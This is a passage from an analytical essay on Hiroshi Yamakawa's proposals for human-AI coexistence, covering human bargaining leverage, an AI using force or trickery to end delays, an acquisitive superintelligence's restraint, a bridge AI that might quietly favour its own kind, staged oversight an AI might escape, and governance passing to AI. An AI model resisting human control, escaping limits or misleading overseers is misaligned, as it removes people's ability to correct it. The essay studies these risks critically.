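Humans would have some bargaining power as long as AI needed their physical work. In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa suggests a mutually beneficial relationship in which people could keep AI's hardware running and AI could offer knowledge that improved their lives. To keep this leverage for longer, people might deliberately delay the 21 technologies that AI would need to sustain itself without them.

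Yamakawa warns that delay could also cause conflict, because an AI that intends to survive may resist it. Suppose an AI society would save 20 units of resources a year by replacing human workers with robots, but people could hold the robots back for ten years. The society would lose 200 units by waiting, so it would have a strong reason to end the delay by force or trickery if that took only 50. But if people demanded less, so that employing them took only 4 units a year more than using robots, the society would lose just 40 units by waiting and would do better to wait. Humans might therefore keep their leverage longer by demanding less.

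A boycott would also require people to act together. It would achieve little if enough workers accepted generous pay to ignore it, or if one country offered to do all the work. Yamakawa also considers the possibility of AI forcing people to work and treating them as mere appendages.

An AI might choose not to take everything even if it cared only about its own gain. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, uses an economic model to argue that an acquisitive superintelligence would show this restraint under surprisingly weak conditions. One reason is that a ruler with a lasting stake in a population can gain by leaving it productive. Suppose an AI could seize 100 units from people once and leave them with nothing, or take 30 units every year. If it valued later gains as much as immediate ones, taking 30 units a year would be worth more after four years. This gives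 people some protection, but losing 30 units a year could still be a heavy burden. They would also be safer if the AI couldn't get the same 30 units with fewer resources by using their land for robots.

Humans' labour is likely to protect them less as robots improve. In *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, Yamakawa suggests studying what else a superintelligence might value in humans, such as their culture, and estimating when it would no longer need humans. People could use that estimate to judge how long they have to find a better safeguard.

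### Mutual alignment and a human-like bridge

In 2024 Yamakawa began to emphasise a lasting relationship between humans and AI more than a handover. Alignment, the effort to make AI act as people intend, usually treats AI as a tool. *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI* ("Human-brain-like AI as a bridge between superintelligence and humanity") (Yamakawa, 2024) instead proposes "mutual alignment", in which humans and superintelligences would recognise each other's sovereignty and dignity and adjust to each other.

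Because a superintelligence might think in ways that people couldn't follow, Yamakawa wants an AI modelled on the human brain to mediate. Researchers could match its computations to activity in the brain, which might help them recognise states such as pain or empathy. It could have five roles:

- Explainer: it helps other AI systems understand how humans think and act.
- Messenger: it explains the reasoning and debates of superintelligences to humans.
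- Preserver: it carries on human culture through similar values and a virtual body.
- Successor: it is a descendant of humanity, and people support its development.
- Advocate: it argues for the survival and welfare of living humans.

This is similar to the digital sapiences of 2023, except that humans are one of two parties to a negotiation. The bridge's role as successor could still conflict with its role as advocate. If it wanted resources for its own kind, it might not argue very hard for people to have them, and people who relied on it to explain the debate might never find out.

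The plan also depends on having a brain-like AI at the right time. Yamakawa wanted to publish a design early, so that developers could adapt the first human-level AI to it, no matter who built that AI. But the leading AI systems are large neural networks not closely modelled on the brain, and it isn't clear how developers would turn one into a brain-like AI without rebuilding it.

### The benevolent convergence hypothesis

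Yamakawa also looked for reasons why a superintelligence might care about humans when it no longer needed them. *Possibility of Superintelligence possessing Universal Altruism* (Yamakawa, 2024) discusses an ethic that values all sentient beings whether or not they are useful. Yamakawa acknowledges that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that high intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, is a reason to doubt that a superintelligence would adopt this ethic. In *Strategic Approaches to Guiding Superintelligence Ethics*, Yamakawa and Hayashi (2024) ask how people might encourage it in an AI they no longer controlled.

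In 2025 this became the benevolent convergence hypothesis, which holds that some advanced AI may arrive at benevolent values under certain conditions. Yamakawa stresses in *Proposing Human Survival Strategy based on the NAIA Vision* that the hypothesis is unproven. The related paper that introduced the NAIA, or "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement", gives a practical reason for assuming it, which is that human efforts would be futile if such convergence were impossible.

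That reason is weak. Hoping that a hypothesis is true may be a reason to study it, but it isn't evidence for it. And if AI never became benevolent by itself, people could still try to align it, control it or avoid building it, and those efforts would matter even more.

The more useful part of the proposal is its account of a dangerous transition, in which AI may stop needing people before it comes to care about them. Suppose AI stops needing people in year 20 and comes to care about them in year 30, and the risk of extinction is 2% in each year between. The total risk would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Shortening the gap to five years would reduce the total to about 10%. People could shorten it by making AI benevolent sooner or by delaying its physical independence, though delay might raise the yearly risk if AI resisted.

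Yamakawa would keep alignment and monitoring during this period. He proposes staged oversight that adjusts an AI's permissions as auditors test it, with firm rules against large-scale harm. He also warns that very strict limits could give an AI a reason to escape them, while weak limits could allow rogue systems to multiply. This seems sensible, but a middle course is hard to find if the AI can hide how it would react to limits.

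### The manifesto and its critics

In June 2025 Yamakawa announced *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, a one-sentence statement for people to sign. It calls for humans, AIs and other intelligences to flourish together and protect one another. Early signatories included Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, and the science fiction writer Satoshi Hase. The announcement presents "equal coexistence with AI" as an alternative to unilateral control.

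The proposal keeps some of the 2023 handover. According to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, an account of a meeting in July 2025, Yamakawa foresees governance moving from human-led to collaborative and finally to AI-led. Friendly AI could also take over managing catastrophic technologies. People would no longer be in charge, though they would have a treaty with AI and organisations of their own.

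A week later, Yamakawa began from the premise that humans hold no privileged position and cannot fully control AI, according to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*. UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham took the opposite position in November 2026, calling on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

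At the first meeting, somebody asked Yamakawa what humans could offer AI. He answered that biological societies had developed robustness and redundancy over a very long time, and that AI could learn from them. But an AI could learn much of this from records, so his answer doesn't explain why it would need living people. The answer also fits poorly with his earlier work, in which he treated biological redundancy mostly as waste.

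Hitoshi Matsubara, an AI researcher and early signatory, argued at the same meeting that AI can be a partner even if it remains a tool. His example was shogi, or Japanese chess. Programs can now beat any human player, yet professionals train with them, and the champion Sota Fujii has brought the game unprecedented attention. This shows that people can still value an activity after machines surpass them at it. The example is weak evidence about living with a superintelligence, because shogi programs don't compete with their users for resources and players can switch them off.

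The participants also discussed why more people hadn't signed. They mentioned religious ideas about humanity's place in the world, instinctive fear, AI companies that want their staff to describe AI as a tool, and the worry that AI might improve too quickly for any partnership to last. This last worry is a serious objection to the proposal, and greater cultural openness to robots wouldn't resolve it.

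An online commenter on the manifesto raised a more basic objection, arguing that equal coexistence with a superintelligence would require people to solve alignment or control first. Otherwise, the commenter argued, the superintelligence could do something catastrophic and eventually would. Another commenter replied that the manifesto implies spending more on these problems, and that coexistence need not be equal, since humans could offer an all-powerful AI very little. On this reading, the manifesto is an attempt to find ways to preserve some human flourishing if control fails, especially if the AI is neither fully aligned nor fully misaligned.

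The reply makes the manifesto more reasonable but more modest. It is hard to reconcile with the announcement, which calls for equality and criticises reliance on alignment. The objection also still applies to the manifesto's main hope. If a superintelligence reliably protected human well-being, most researchers would say alignment was largely solved. A plan for partial failure could still be valuable, because an AI with some concern for people might treat them better if cooperation also benefited it.

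### Emergent Machine Ethics

Yamakawa's main hope for giving AI such concern is Emergent Machine Ethics, his research programme on how ethical norms might form among AI systems and people. By December 2025 it had three parts. One uses game theory and simulations to find out when cooperative norms become stable. Another would let humans and AI systems evaluate one another's behaviour, and let AI refuse to help with weapons or malicious software. The last would give AI human values as a starting point, and its ethics could then develop further.

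In January 2026, the programme held a workshop in Singapore with researchers who use formal methods, which specify rules in advance. The organisers received 23 papers, according to the *Report on the First International Workshop on Emergent Machine Ethics*. Slavkovik, Yamakawa and colleagues (2026) edited the proceedings in *Machine Ethics*.

Emergent Machine Ethics is only partly an alternative to alignment, because it would use familiar alignment methods, such as training AI to imitate people or to infer what they want, to supply the starting values. If those methods gave AI the wrong values, the ethics it developed later might build on them.

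Stable norms among AI systems might not be good for humans. Suppose protecting people uses 1 unit of each AI's resources a year, and any AI that refuses loses 5 units if others catch it. If they catch 30% of those that refuse, the expected penalty is 1.5 units, so an AI loses less by protecting people. If they catch only 10%, the expected penalty falls to 0.5 units and the norm may collapse. But AI systems could use the same penalties to enforce the opposite norm, by punishing any member that used resources to protect humans. Game theory can help explain how either norm would last once most of the society followed it, but people would still have to find a way to make the protective norm more likely.
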